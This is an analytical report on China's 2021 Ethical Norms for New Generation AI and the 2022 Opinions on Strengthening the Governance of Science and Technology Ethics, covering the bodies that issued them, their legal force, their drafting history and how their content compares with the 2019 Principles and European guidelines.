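# China's 2022 Opinions on Science and Technology Ethics and the 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation AI

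## The two documents and the bodies behind them

Two Chinese documents set out ethical requirements for people who work on new technology. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (the Norms), published by a committee of experts on 25 September 2021, covers only AI. *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the Opinions), published jointly by the Communist Party and the central government on 20 March 2022, covers every field of research. Which document carries more weight, and whether the Opinions grew out of the Norms as the dates might suggest, depends largely on the bodies behind them.

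The Norms consist of six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones, addressed to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them, and the introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that they contain no means of enforcement or punishments. The Opinions set out a whole system for governing ethics in science and technology. The full English text, CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), begins with five principles, divides ethics review among a national commission, the ministries, local governments and the institutions that do research, and lists sanctions.

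### Who approved the Opinions and who issued them

The General Office of the Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions. These offices send out instructions for the Party leadership and the cabinet, and a document that both sign carries the authority of Party and state together. The Opinions are commonly attributed to the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, but it only approved the text, on 17 December 2021. Some accounts leave out the Party. *How China regulates ethical issues in 'AI+life science'*, by the Beijing lawyers Zhou and Sun (2022), credits "the State Council and other authorities".

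The Commission began in 2013 as a "leading small group", a committee that brings together the heads of agencies that otherwise work separately. Its job was to make sure that the reform programme the Party's Central Committee had adopted that year was carried out. Grünberg and Brussee's *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator* describes how the group became a permanent commission in 2018, with at least two dozen leaders of ministerial rank under Xi. In practice, they write, it outranks the State Council. It sets priorities in a yearly work plan, leaves the drafting to ministries and follows progress through reports. *Xi's Control Room*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, also describes the Commission's task as supervising the drafting of priority reforms.

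The substance of a policy is settled once the Commission approves it. According to Grünberg and Brussee, a policy that the Commission has passed counts as in effect unless the Commission states otherwise. But the Commission is a Party organ with no formal power to make state law or policy, so another body has to formally issue the text, often weeks or months later. They give the example of the plan for a national park system, which the Commission passed in July 2017 and the Central Committee and the State Council formally issued two months later. The Opinions took three months to go from the Commission's approval to formal issue.

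The Commission's approval is a sign of priority, but not a rare one. It met 61 times between early 2014 and the end of 2021 and considered 516 documents, about eight per meeting. In December 2021 it passed five. *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议* (2021), a report by the state news agency 新华社, lists the ethics text, then titled "Guiding Opinions", with papers on a unified national market, government regulation, leading universities and private pensions.

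### The committee that wrote the Norms

The Norms come from a different source, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. The plan is best known for aiming to make China a leading centre of AI innovation, but it also contains a timetable for rules. According to Shen and Liu in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, the government was to have initial ethical norms by 2020, initial laws and regulations and a capacity for security assessment by 2025, and a more complete system of laws and norms by 2030.

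To carry out the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) held a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017, where it set up a promotion office involving 15 ministries and commissions. The meeting also created a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 members, most of them academics and five from industry. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes the committee's purpose as advising on development plans and major projects. The committee is easy to confuse with the body that wrote the Norms, especially because the policy scholar Xue Lan (薛澜) of Tsinghua University belonged to both.

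That body is the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the AI Governance Committee). The promotion office created it in March 2019, and according to Shen and Liu it was MOST that invited the scholars. New America's *Translation* (2019), published by a Washington think tank, simply names MOST as the founder. The two versions are compatible, since MOST had led the creation of the office in the first place. The committee's task was to study policy recommendations on AI governance and to look for areas of international cooperation. In June 2019 it had seven members:

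- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi, of Megvii Technology, a maker of facial recognition software

No ministry official was on this list. The committee published its first text, the Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 Principles), in its own name on 17 June 2019, and the Norms followed two years later. MOST's influence is visible throughout, but the committee was a group of professors and company scientists with no power to give orders. A ministry that wanted to make the committee's advice binding would have had to reissue it in the ministry's own name.

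It is unclear whether the committee is still active. Web and news searches found no meetings or texts of the committee's from 2024 to 2026, though members' biographies still mention their roles. Tsinghua University's *薛澜*, an undated profile, lists Xue as chair, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) listed Zeng as a member in April of that year. In October 2026, 薛 (2026) wrote about global AI governance, the committee's subject, in *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建*, but the byline gives only Tsinghua posts. This is weak evidence, since the byline also omits the deanship listed in the Tsinghua profile. Still, nothing indicates that the committee is active, and it may well have lapsed without an announcement.

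### What kind of document binds whom

Chinese technology policy in this field comes in four kinds of document, which tend to sound alike in English translation. The table compares their force. Its examples of ministerial measures are the general rules on ethics review that ten bodies issued in September 2023 (the 2023 Review Measures) and the rules for AI that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued in March 2026 (the 2026 AI Measures).

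| Kind of document | Example | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Drug Administration Law | Everyone within its scope | Penalties laid down in statute |
| Joint opinions of the two General Offices | The Opinions | Regions and departments directly; researchers and institutions mainly through them | Discipline for officials and Party members; for others, sanctions that ministries, funders and employers impose under existing rules |
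| Measures of one or more ministries | 2023 Review Measures, 2026 AI Measures | Institutions and people in the ministries' fields | Administrative action within the ministries' powers, and penalties under the laws to which the measures refer |
| Norms of an expert committee | The 2019 Principles, the Norms | Nobody, in law | Nothing, unless a contract, an employer or a later rule adopts the text |

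Zhou and Sun note that the Drug Administration Law requires an ethics review for every clinical trial, and that a trial cannot go ahead without clearance. AI had no comparable law of its own when Shen and Liu wrote. Delegates to the National People's Congress had proposed AI bills in 2018, 2019 and 2021, but the authorities had mostly treated them as matters for further study. One reason, according to Shen and Liu, was the worry that a law on such a new technology would soon be out of date.

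Measures are harder to classify because the word in the title does not show their legal status. A ministry can issue them as formal departmental rules, which can create modest penalties of their own, or as ordinary administrative documents, which cannot.

Soft law is at the bottom of the scale. It consists of written standards that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. Shen and Liu list the ways such standards still take hold: companies adopt them voluntarily or write them into contracts, industry bodies apply them to members, and those who ignore them suffer in public opinion and competition. A technical standard can also become binding when a law refers to it, as can the wording of an expert norm if a ministry copies it into a rule.

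The Opinions are harder to classify, and the literature disagrees about them. Shen and Liu class government opinions in general as soft law, "a kind of nonmandatory guidance document", but the text they discuss under that heading is the 2019 Principles, the work of the expert committee. Zhou and Sun call the Opinions "a comprehensive legal framework". Neither description fits well. The General Offices sent the Opinions out with a notice requiring all regions and departments to implement them, which goes well beyond guidance. For research institutions, the Opinions list sanctions against people who break the ethics requirements: orders to stop the work, recovery of funding, loss of honours and professional certificates, and a temporary ban from government-funded research. The responsible ministry, the funder or the employer is to impose these sanctions, but must do so "in accordance with law".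 The Opinions also call for important ethics norms to become laws and regulations in due course, which would make little sense if the document were already a statute. They are probably best described as a binding instruction to officials and, for everyone else, an announcement of rules to come.

The Opinions are not law, but ministries have reason to obey them, both because ministries answer to the State Council, whose General Office signed the document, and because of the Party's authority. Grünberg and Brussee call administrative rank one of the most valuable resources in the Chinese bureaucracy. The chair of a leading group, for example, normally stands at least half a rank above its members and can therefore settle disputes between them. Nearly all ministers and provincial leaders are Party members, and the Party controls their careers. Under the Opinions, officials who violate the ethics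 requirements face punishment as public servants, and Party members also face Party discipline. Ministries and localities must report regularly on their oversight work to the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission (the National Ethics Commission).

This kind of authority reaches a private company only through a ministry, a funder or a court applying some other rule. It also doesn't guarantee results inside the state. Grünberg and Brussee think central commissions probably just move implementation problems to other parts of the bureaucracy.

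### The gene-editing case and the National Ethics Commission

The general track began in biology. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first genome-edited babies, which drew protest in China and abroad. In *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理*, a study of the role of learned societies in research ethics, 潘 and 杨 (2023) recall that the Chinese societies for cell biology and for genetics published a joint statement the day after the announcement, urging specialists to follow the rules of their profession.

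In March 2019 a study group under the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for a bioethics commission under the State Council, and the Academy published the proposal as *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019). According to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019), the Deepening Reform Commission approved a plan for a broader body on 24 July 2019, a national committee on the ethics of science and technology as a whole. Zhou and Sun date the National Ethics Commission's founding to that October. According to 新华社's report of the December 2021 meeting, the Party's central leadership formed it. Under the Opinions, the Commission guides and coordinates the ethics system, and MOST runs its secretariat day to day.

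How far the scandal caused all this has to be inferred. *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* (Jia 2019), a news report in *Nature*, links the decision to the scandal by timing, since the decision came less than a year after He's announcement. But Zhai Xiaomei, deputy head of a medical ethics committee at the National Health Commission, said in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (Wang 2019) that people had long called for a single top-level committee. The scandal more likely made an existing proposal urgent than created it.

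Both tracks were under way in 2019, when the 2019 Principles appeared five weeks before the Deepening Reform Commission's July meeting. The AI track grew out of an industrial plan, and the science and technology ethics track out of a medical scandal. MOST worked on both. It had assembled the committee that wrote the Norms, and it published a first draft of the Opinions in July 2021, two months before the Norms came out.

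### The documents in order

- July 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- 17 June 2019: the AI Governance Committee publishes the 2019 Principles.
- 24 July 2019: the Deepening Reform Commission approves the plan for a National Ethics Commission.
- July 2021: MOST releases a draft of the Opinions, under the title "Guiding Opinions".
- 25 September 2021: the AI Governance Committee publishes the Norms.
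- 17 December 2021: the Deepening Reform Commission approves the text of the Opinions.
- 20 March 2022: the Opinions appear, issued by the two General Offices.
- September 2023: ten bodies issue the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), for all fields.
- 20 March 2026: MIIT and nine other bodies issue the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial).

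## From the 2019 Principles to the 2021 Norms

The AI Governance Committee described the Norms in their preamble as refining and implementing the 2019 Principles, and most of the content does come from the Principles. But the committee also turned a general statement about AI development into duties for particular groups of people, and it dropped some of what it had written in 2019.

### The eight principles of 2019

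The committee addressed the 2019 Principles to all parties involved in developing AI. They fill two pages, with a heading and a short paragraph for each:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and respect human rights.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should protect the interests of everyone affected and eliminate bias and discrimination, from data collection to the finished application.
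3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups to adapt, without data or platform monopolies.
4. Respect for privacy: individuals should know and choose what happens to their data, and be able to withdraw permission.
5. Security and controllability: systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable.
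6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others should discipline themselves, obey the law and set up ways of holding people to account.
7. Open collaboration: disciplines, sectors and countries should work towards an international framework, with respect for each country's own approach.
8. Agile governance: those who govern AI should respect the way the technology develops, deal with risks promptly and study the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

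The term "agile governance" is closely associated with the committee's chair, Xue Lan. In *Agile Governance*, a summer 2026 interview with the podcast host Kuo, Xue said that AI will already have changed by the time regulators finish a comprehensive set of rules, so they have to accept gaps, move fast and stop treating companies as the enemy.

### The structure of the Norms

The Norms are longer, and the committee set them out like a regulation, with 25 articles in six chapters. The first chapter contains the purpose, the scope and six basic requirements for all AI activities: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. The next four chapters set specific requirements, each for one kind of activity, and the last covers implementation.

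| Activity | What it covers | Specific requirements, by article |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Planning, policy, law, technical standards, allocation of resources, supervision | 5 agile governance; 6 setting an example; 7 proper use of power; 8 risk prevention; 9 inclusiveness and openness |
| Research and development | Scientific research, technology and product development | 10 self-discipline; 11 data quality; 12 security and transparency; 13 avoiding bias and discrimination |
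| Supply | Production, operation and sale | 14 market rules; 15 quality control; 16 users' rights; 17 emergency safeguards |
| Use | Purchase, consumption and operation | 18 well-intentioned use; 19 avoiding misuse and abuse; 20 no illegal or malicious use; 21 feedback; 22 skills |

"Management" in the Norms is largely the work of government. Under Article 7, those who manage AI must define the limits of their own powers, protect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and not use power improperly to infringe anyone's lawful rights. The 2019 Principles had no equivalent. The government's role is easy to miss in English, where AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the Norms as applying primarily to the private sector.

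### Where the eight principles went

Some parts of the 2019 Principles have clear successors in the 2021 Norms. Agile governance keeps its name in Article 5. Open collaboration became Article 9, where the committee again encouraged exchange across disciplines, fields, regions and borders, but no longer mentioned an international framework or respect for each country's approach. The warning against data and platform monopolies moved from a clause of the third principle to Article 14, which prohibits suppliers from using such monopolies to disrupt competition.

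The committee divided most of the other principles between the basic requirements and the specific ones. Harmony and friendliness became the basic requirement on human well-being, and that principle's warnings about misuse went into Articles 19 and 20. Fairness is the second basic requirement and also appears in Article 13, and privacy is the third. Security and controllability became the fourth requirement and much of Article 12, which repeats the 2019 list of desirable qualities almost word for word and adds that systems should be understandable, verifiable and predictable. Shared responsibility became the requirement on accountability, and its call for self-discipline moved to Article 10.

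The third principle, inclusivity and sharing, lost the most. The Norms keep its clause on monopolies and its general idea that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, but omit its goals of narrowing regional gaps, upgrading industries and closing the digital divide. These were national development goals that no single developer or buyer could achieve. The 2019 principle also aimed to help vulnerable groups adapt better to AI, while under the Norms, providers of AI products and services should offer these groups alternatives where necessary.

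The Norms are more detailed than the 2019 Principles, but some of their wording is weaker. The Principles called for avoiding misuse and prohibited both abuse and malicious use. The Norms call for avoiding both misuse and abuse, and the outright prohibition covers only illegal and malicious use. Similarly, the Principles told developers to eliminate bias and discrimination. Under Article 13 of the Norms, developers should avoid possible bias and "strive" for systems that do not discriminate.

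### What the committee added

The largest addition is the chapter for buyers and users. The 2019 Principles already called for users to act responsibly and obey the law, but the Norms list specific duties. Users should assess a product before using it, learn its limits, acquire the skills to operate it safely and respect other people's right not to use AI. If they notice security flaws, gaps in the law or regulation that has fallen behind, they should report these problems and help solve them. Because "use" includes purchasing, these duties apply to a hospital that buys diagnostic software as well as to the doctor who operates it.

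The Norms' requirement on controllability also goes well beyond the 2019 Principles, which treated controllability as a quality that developers should improve in their systems. The Norms add that humans have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction at any time and to halt a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. (AGORA's English text has "meaningful human control", but the Chinese contains no word for "meaningful".) Under Article 16, suppliers should support some of these rights by telling users when a product contains AI and giving them a simple way to switch the AI off.

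It is less clear who has the right to halt a system. A customer can end a conversation with a chatbot, but can hardly shut down a service that millions of others are using. Article 17 requires suppliers to be ready to help "relevant entities" intervene in a system in accordance with the law, which suggests that the committee expected operators and authorities to handle such a shutdown.

The Norms make two further additions, which concern people rather than systems. The 2019 Principles called for a clear division of responsibility among developers, users and beneficiaries. The Norms add that humans are always ultimately responsible, so nobody can shift the blame to a machine. The last of the six basic requirements, ethical literacy, is new as a heading. Under it, people should learn about AI ethics, take part in discussions and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the ethical risks.

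### The missing clause on more advanced AI

The eighth principle of 2019 ended with a call for continuous research into the potential risks of more advanced AI. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), published three weeks earlier, had similarly encouraged research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The idea may have come from that text, since its lead drafter, Zeng Yi, also sat on the AI Governance Committee.

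The Norms contain no such call. Under Article 8, managers should study the potential risks of AI development, monitor them and set up early warnings, but the article does not single out future systems. The committee gave no reason for the change. The new format is a plausible explanation, because the Norms list duties for people who make, sell and use present products, while research into AI that does not yet exist is a task for governments and laboratories. The subject has since returned to Chinese AI ethics. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

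### Similar words in China and Europe

Many of the headings in the 2019 Principles resemble the requirements in guidelines that a European Commission expert group had published in April 2019. Those seven requirements included privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) argue that the resemblance is partly superficial. In their reading, the European group wanted to protect individuals from specific harms, while the Chinese committee wanted to steer AI towards the good of society as a whole. They trace the European aim to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism, and the Chinese aim to Confucian ideas of harmony and virtuous government.

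Fung and Etienne's best evidence is the treatment of fairness. The European guidelines refer to gender, ethnicity and disability, whereas the Chinese principles refer to industries, regions and monopolies. Their comparison of how strongly the documents are worded is weaker. They contrast a European demand that AI "must be fair" with a Chinese one to eliminate discrimination "as much as possible". That qualification appears in the English version they used, China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but not in the Chinese original or New America's translation. Their other example, that China asks developers only to "continuously improve" transparency, is accurate.

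Fung and Etienne also write that the Chinese approach is concerned with what AI is doing, not what it might become. The eighth principle contradicts this, even in China Daily's version. The description fits the Norms better, though Fung and Etienne were working before the Norms appeared.

The Chinese privacy principle opposes any illegal collection or use of personal information and contains no exception for the state. According to Fung and Etienne, however, it restrains only companies and malicious actors and leaves the state with full access to personal data, whereas Europeans expect protection from both companies and the state. This contrast depends on what Chinese law and practice allow the authorities to do, rather than on the principle's wording. The text of Article 7 of the Norms goes further by covering officials, but names no body to which a citizen could complain.

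Overall, the Norms are closer to the European text than the 2019 Principles were. They contain more individual rights and more prohibitions, and their requirement on human control resembles the European one on "human agency and oversight", for which the 2019 Principles had no heading. The shift probably happened because the committee wrote a short statement of aims in 2019 and a list of duties in 2021, and lists of duties tend to look alike. Confucian tradition is a less likely explanation, because the shift took only two years. Fung and Etienne's general warning still holds, because the same duty means something different where people can enforce it.

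### Self-discipline instead of penalties

The committee relied mainly on people to apply the Norms to themselves. Under Article 10, developers should build ethics into every stage of their work, review that work themselves and refrain from unethical research. AGORA translates this self-review as "self-censorship", which wrongly suggests a restriction on speech. Article 13 mentions ethics review for data collection and algorithm development, but does not specify who should carry it out, what procedure they should follow or what power they have to stop a project.

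Under the final chapter, the committee interprets the Norms and guides their implementation (Article 23). Government departments, companies, universities and associations may write more detailed rules based on the Norms (Article 24). The committee was to revise the Norms as AI developed (Article 25). The same article says the Norms took effect on publication, so AGORA's label "not yet enacted" is misleading.

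CSET pointed out that the Norms contain no penalties. This matters less for the articles on following data law, respecting intellectual property and meeting quality standards, because any penalties are in separate rules. It matters most for the new material, such as the right to leave an interaction, self-review and the duties of users.

There was a respectable case for soft law at the time. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI outpaces regulators and raises problems that fall outside any existing agency's remit. Voluntary standards are quick to write and revise, and several can be tried at once. Marchant still considered them second-best, because responsible companies comply while others don't, and some use the standards to look better than they are. Xue's reasons were similar to Marchant's arguments in favor. In an undated interview about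 the release of the Norms at the 2021 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, Xue said that they would give companies clear guidance and the government a useful yardstick. Xue also warned that problems left alone could grow until the public turned against the technology.

Europe had also started with voluntary guidelines. Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, describe soft law as a trial run for binding rules and cite the European Commission, which proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. Europe was already moving to legislation with penalties by the time the Norms came out. The AI Governance Committee could not issue binding rules, so it had to choose between publishing voluntary norms and waiting for a ministry to act.

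In *论软法的实施机制* (2024), Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, lists the Norms among many AI ethics codes that suffer from an "effectiveness deficit". Shen cites a 2020 count by AlgorithmWatch, which found enforcement mechanisms in only 10 of more than 160 sets of guidelines. Shen also cites an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers made a series of ethical decisions. Reading their profession's code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to their answers. The experiment tested a single reading of an American code, so it is weak evidence of what an employer could achieve by building a code into daily work.

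There is little Chinese evidence, and it is not encouraging. Zeng, Liang and Zhang report that Megvii, Alibaba and Tencent drew up ethics codes and set up committees after the government called for ethical governance. These are roughly the steps Article 24 encourages, although Megvii published its code in 2019, before the Norms, and Alibaba announced its committee only in September 2022, after the Opinions. Zeng and colleagues found no published review case or transparency report from any of the three companies.

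Shen still thinks soft law is worth keeping, because it can adapt to many technologies and apply across borders, and because others can enforce it. Government buyers can insist on compliance, funders can make it a condition of grants, and journals can refuse papers that fall short. The Norms left these options open but did not require anyone to use them.

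## The Opinions of 2022 compared with the Norms

The Opinions came out six months after the Norms and contain much of what the Norms lack, including committees that can refuse to approve a project and sanctions for people who break the rules. The drafting history suggests that the two documents were not stages of a single plan, though they could easily be read that way.

### The draft of July 2021

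MOST published a first version for public comment on 28 July 2021, almost two months before the Norms. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021) already contained the five ethical principles of the final text, in the same order and in much the same words. In the final version they are:

1. Human well-being: research should serve economic and social progress, people's livelihoods and the environment.
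2. Right to life: researchers should avoid harming people's safety or their physical and mental health as far as possible, respect dignity and privacy, and protect participants' right to know and to choose.
3. Fairness and justice: researchers should respect religious and cultural differences and prevent discrimination and prejudice.
4. Reasonable control of risk: researchers should assess uncertainties objectively, prevent misuse and abuse of results, and avoid endangering social, public, biological or ecological security.
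5. Openness and transparency: the public should have a reasonable part in research, and there should be a way of disclosing work that raises major or sensitive ethical issues.

MOST could not have taken these principles from the published Norms, which did not yet exist. Ministry staff may have seen early versions before July, since the AI Governance Committee went through rounds of research, drafting and consultation, according to MOST's announcement of the Norms. But the two lists are too different for one to be a copy of the other. The right to life is not a heading in the Norms. Openness is in the heading of Article 9, but there it mainly means exchange across disciplines and borders, not the disclosure of sensitive research. Human control, the most distinctive requirement in the Norms, is missing from the draft Opinions. The second principle in the draft, which also covers laboratory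 animals, reads like the ethics of medical research, which fits the Opinions' origin in the gene-editing scandal.

The official account does not mention the Norms either. In Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022), vice-minister Xiangli Bin of MOST said that the principles drew on international rules and consensus as well as on China's stage of development and culture, and that experts in science, technology, ethics and law had developed them after extensive research. A press report may omit details of the drafting, but MOST had supported both projects and had no obvious reason to hide a link between them.

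### What changed before the final text

The Deepening Reform Commission approved the Opinions on 17 December 2021. Xi Jinping listed all five principles at the meeting, according to Xinhua. The Norms had been public for almost three months by then, so there was time to bring the Opinions into line with them, but the changes to the draft did not do so.

The most important change for AI concerns legislation. The draft promised research on laws for "key areas" of ethics, with no list and no date. The final text names life sciences, medicine and AI, and schedules the research for the 2021 to 2025 Five-Year Plan period. It commits China to studying legislation in that period, but not to passing an AI law. It also calls for rules on ethics oversight in China's basic legislation on scientific innovation, which could cover AI without a separate law.

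Supervision of risky research also became firmer. In July, MOST proposed only to study a list of high-risk activities and to "explore" a public register. The final text requires the National Ethics Commission to draw up the list and anyone who carries out high-risk work to register it. Ministries and local authorities must also set up expert re-examination, a second check on the decisions of an institution's own ethics review committee. *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good* (Wu, 2022) quotes Dai Guoqing, the head of MOST's supervision department, who named AI as one of the key fields for the list and expected the list to appear within the year.

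The sanctions, however, became milder. The draft allowed permanent bans from government-funded research and bans on doing the relevant kind of research with any funding. The final version kept only a temporary ban from government-funded work. This matters for AI because a company that trains models with its own money has no state grant to lose, although a ministry can still order it to stop the work.

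One deletion moved the Opinions further from the Norms. The draft let research participants choose "whether to participate or withdraw". The final version keeps their right to know and to choose but no longer mentions withdrawal, perhaps because the drafters thought the right to choose already included it. On this point the draft had been unusually close to the Norms, which were published between the two versions and give AI users, rather than research participants, the right to leave an interaction.

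### "Agile governance" and other shared phrases

The main evidence that the Opinions borrowed from the Norms is shared vocabulary, and it is weak. Both texts contain the phrase "agile governance" (敏捷治理) and refer to human well-being, people's "sense of gain" and a "community of common destiny for humanity". But "agile governance" was one of the eight headings in the 2019 Principles, which also mention human well-being and the common destiny of humanity. MOST had helped to set up the committee that wrote the Principles, so its staff would have known the wording long before 2021. The July draft of the Opinions also already contained "agile governance".

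The two texts also use "agile governance" differently. In the Opinions, it means early warning, tracking of risks and quick, flexible changes to rules. Article 5 of the Norms is more about patience, and says managers should respect the way AI develops, understand its potential and limits, keep improving their methods and avoid chasing quick results. On this point the Opinions are closer to the 2019 Principles, which call for dealing with risks promptly, than to the Norms. If MOST did borrow the phrase from the AI Governance Committee, it probably took it from the Principles.

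A better sign of borrowing would be wording that appears in the Norms and the final Opinions but not in the July draft, and there is at least one example. Article 8 of the Norms calls for stronger "bottom-line thinking and risk awareness", which roughly means preparing for the worst case. The draft mentions only bottom-line thinking, near the end, while the final Opinions include the whole phrase in their opening section. But the phrase is ordinary Party language, and Xinhua's report shows that the December meeting also used it, so the meeting is a more likely source than Article 8.

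Another change supports this explanation. The draft described its approach as 以人为中心, "centred on people", similar to 以人为本 in the Norms. The final Opinions replaced the draft's phrase with 以人民为中心的发展思想, the Party's formula for development centred on *the* people. English translations render all three as "people-centred", which makes the texts look more alike than they are.

### Which text ranks higher

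The Opinions rank higher than the Norms because they come from the Party and state leadership, while the Norms come from a committee of experts. But neither text cites the other, so their exact relationship is unclear. The Norms name the 2017 development plan and the 2019 Principles as their basis, while the Opinions name no earlier text on AI.

The Opinions call for ethics norms and guidelines for life sciences, medicine and AI, and for important norms to become laws and regulations. It is unclear whether the existing Norms count among these. The heading of the relevant clause refers to "formulating and improving" norms, which could include improving an existing text, but the clause's sentence on AI mentions only formulating them. The July draft had already called for such norms, and the final version does not mention that the AI Governance Committee had since published a set.

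The division of labour in the Opinions also gave the Norms no special status. The member institutions of the National Ethics Commission are responsible for formulating ethics norms, each within its own field, and the AI Governance Committee, which issued the Norms, has no role.

### Was "Opinions" a downgrade?

The draft and the text that the Deepening Reform Commission approved in December were both titled "Guiding Opinions". By March, the title no longer included the word "guiding" (指导). In a note to its translation, CSET describes this as a downgrade in authority to "mere 'Opinions'".

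The official rules on documents do not support that description. CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, a copy of the Chinese rules posted by a US government commission on China, lists 15 types of document, from resolutions and decisions to letters and minutes. One type is "Opinions", which present views on important problems and ways of handling them. "Guiding Opinions" is not on the list, so documents with that title are formally Opinions.

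The two General Offices use both titles. In 2018 they issued "Guiding Opinions" on how to evaluate skilled professionals. The December 2021 meeting approved both "Opinions" on a unified national market and "Guiding Opinions" on government regulation, and the market was at least as important a subject. Officials may attach some informal meaning to the word "Guiding", but CSET gives no evidence for a difference in rank.

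A document's authority depends much more on who issues it. Under the same rules, the general offices of the Party and government may send instructions to lower Party committees and governments if their leaders authorise it. Other departments may not, although a ministry can write to lower governments about specific matters that the government has approved. MOST therefore could not have given the Opinions the same reach in its own name. The July draft already contained instructions for "Party committees and governments at all levels", so MOST probably wrote it for a higher body to issue, and the change of title did not alter that.

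Other joint Opinions have had large effects. In 2021 the two General Offices issued Opinions on reducing homework and private tutoring. Many tutoring schools could no longer fulfil their contracts, and parents and schools ended up in court. Fan Ying's (2024) study of how courts treat joint Party and government documents, *论党政机关联合制定文件的司法适用*, describes cases in Shaanxi province where the court accepted the new policy as a fundamental change of circumstances. The Green Finance & Development Center (2026) advised readers to treat joint Opinions on energy saving as "highly influential", even though they were not regulations.

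Such joint documents have limited force in court. Fan, a legal scholar at Chongqing University, collected 1,322 judgments up to the end of 2022 that involved joint documents from central and local bodies. Judges used the documents to explain their reasoning but never as the direct basis for a ruling. Where an administrative rule covered the same matter, they used the joint document only to support it. In 135 of the judgments, citizens or companies had asked the court to review a joint document's legality, and no court agreed.

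Fan concludes that joint documents that set general policy need administrative rules to put them into practice. The Opinions fit this pattern, and the 2023 Review Measures cite the Opinions as one of their bases. An AI company could expect the Opinions to change what ministries demand of it, but a court would be unlikely to rule against the company based on the Opinions alone.

### What each text stresses

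The texts overlap on well-being, fairness and risk. The table shows where they differ most.

| Subject | The Opinions | The Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Field | All science and technology, with AI as one of three key areas | AI only |
| Activities | Research, technology development and related work | Management, research and development, supply and use |
| People they mainly protect | Research participants and the public | Users and others whom AI affects |
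| Privacy | A clause under the right to life | One of six basic requirements |
| Human control of systems | No provision | Rights to refuse AI, leave an interaction or halt a system |
| Fair competition | No provision | Article 14, including data and platform monopolies |
| Ethics review | Committee approval for work involving people or laboratory animals; risk assessment or review for other work | One mention, in Article 13 |
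| High-risk work | National list, registration and expert re-examination | General monitoring and early warning |
| Breaches | Sanctions from ministries, funders and employers; Party discipline for members | No penalties |

The two documents cover different activities, which explains many of their other differences. The Opinions follow a project from the research proposal to the publication and application of its results. If a company tests a chatbot on volunteers, the Opinions apply to the company and protect the volunteers. Once the company sells the chatbot, the Norms are more relevant because they cover marketing, customer complaints and misuse by buyers. The Opinions also address applications, since they direct researchers to prevent misuse, but they contain no duties for an ordinary customer.

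Human control is probably missing from the Opinions for the same reason. A right to switch off a machine makes sense for AI but not for a gene therapy or a new chemical, and the Opinions had to cover all of them. It is also unsurprising that a text about research ethics has no rules on competition. The Opinions do cover privacy, but as part of the respect due to a person in a study, along with dignity and bodily safety. The Norms treat privacy as a data problem, with rules on consent, theft and leaks. Much of the trouble with AI begins with data from people who never took part in a study, so the Norms are more useful on privacy.

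The Opinions and the Norms use the word "transparency" differently. The Opinions apply it to research, saying that institutions should disclose sensitive projects and give truthful information about their work. Article 12 of the Norms lists it with explainability and reliability as a quality of the AI system. A laboratory could therefore be open about a project whose AI system nobody can explain.

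The Opinions are stronger on procedure. They make universities, hospitals, institutes and companies responsible for ethics in their own organisations and require them to give their review committees what they need to work independently. Joint projects with foreign partners must pass review in each partner's country. The Norms encourage international cooperation but do not require such reviews.

It is less clear which AI developers need a committee. CSET's English text requires one at any organisation that works in life sciences, medicine or AI, "or" whose research touches on sensitive areas. The Chinese text has no "or" and requires a committee at organisations in such fields only if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. An AI company with no sensitive research would therefore need a committee under the English text but not under the Chinese one.

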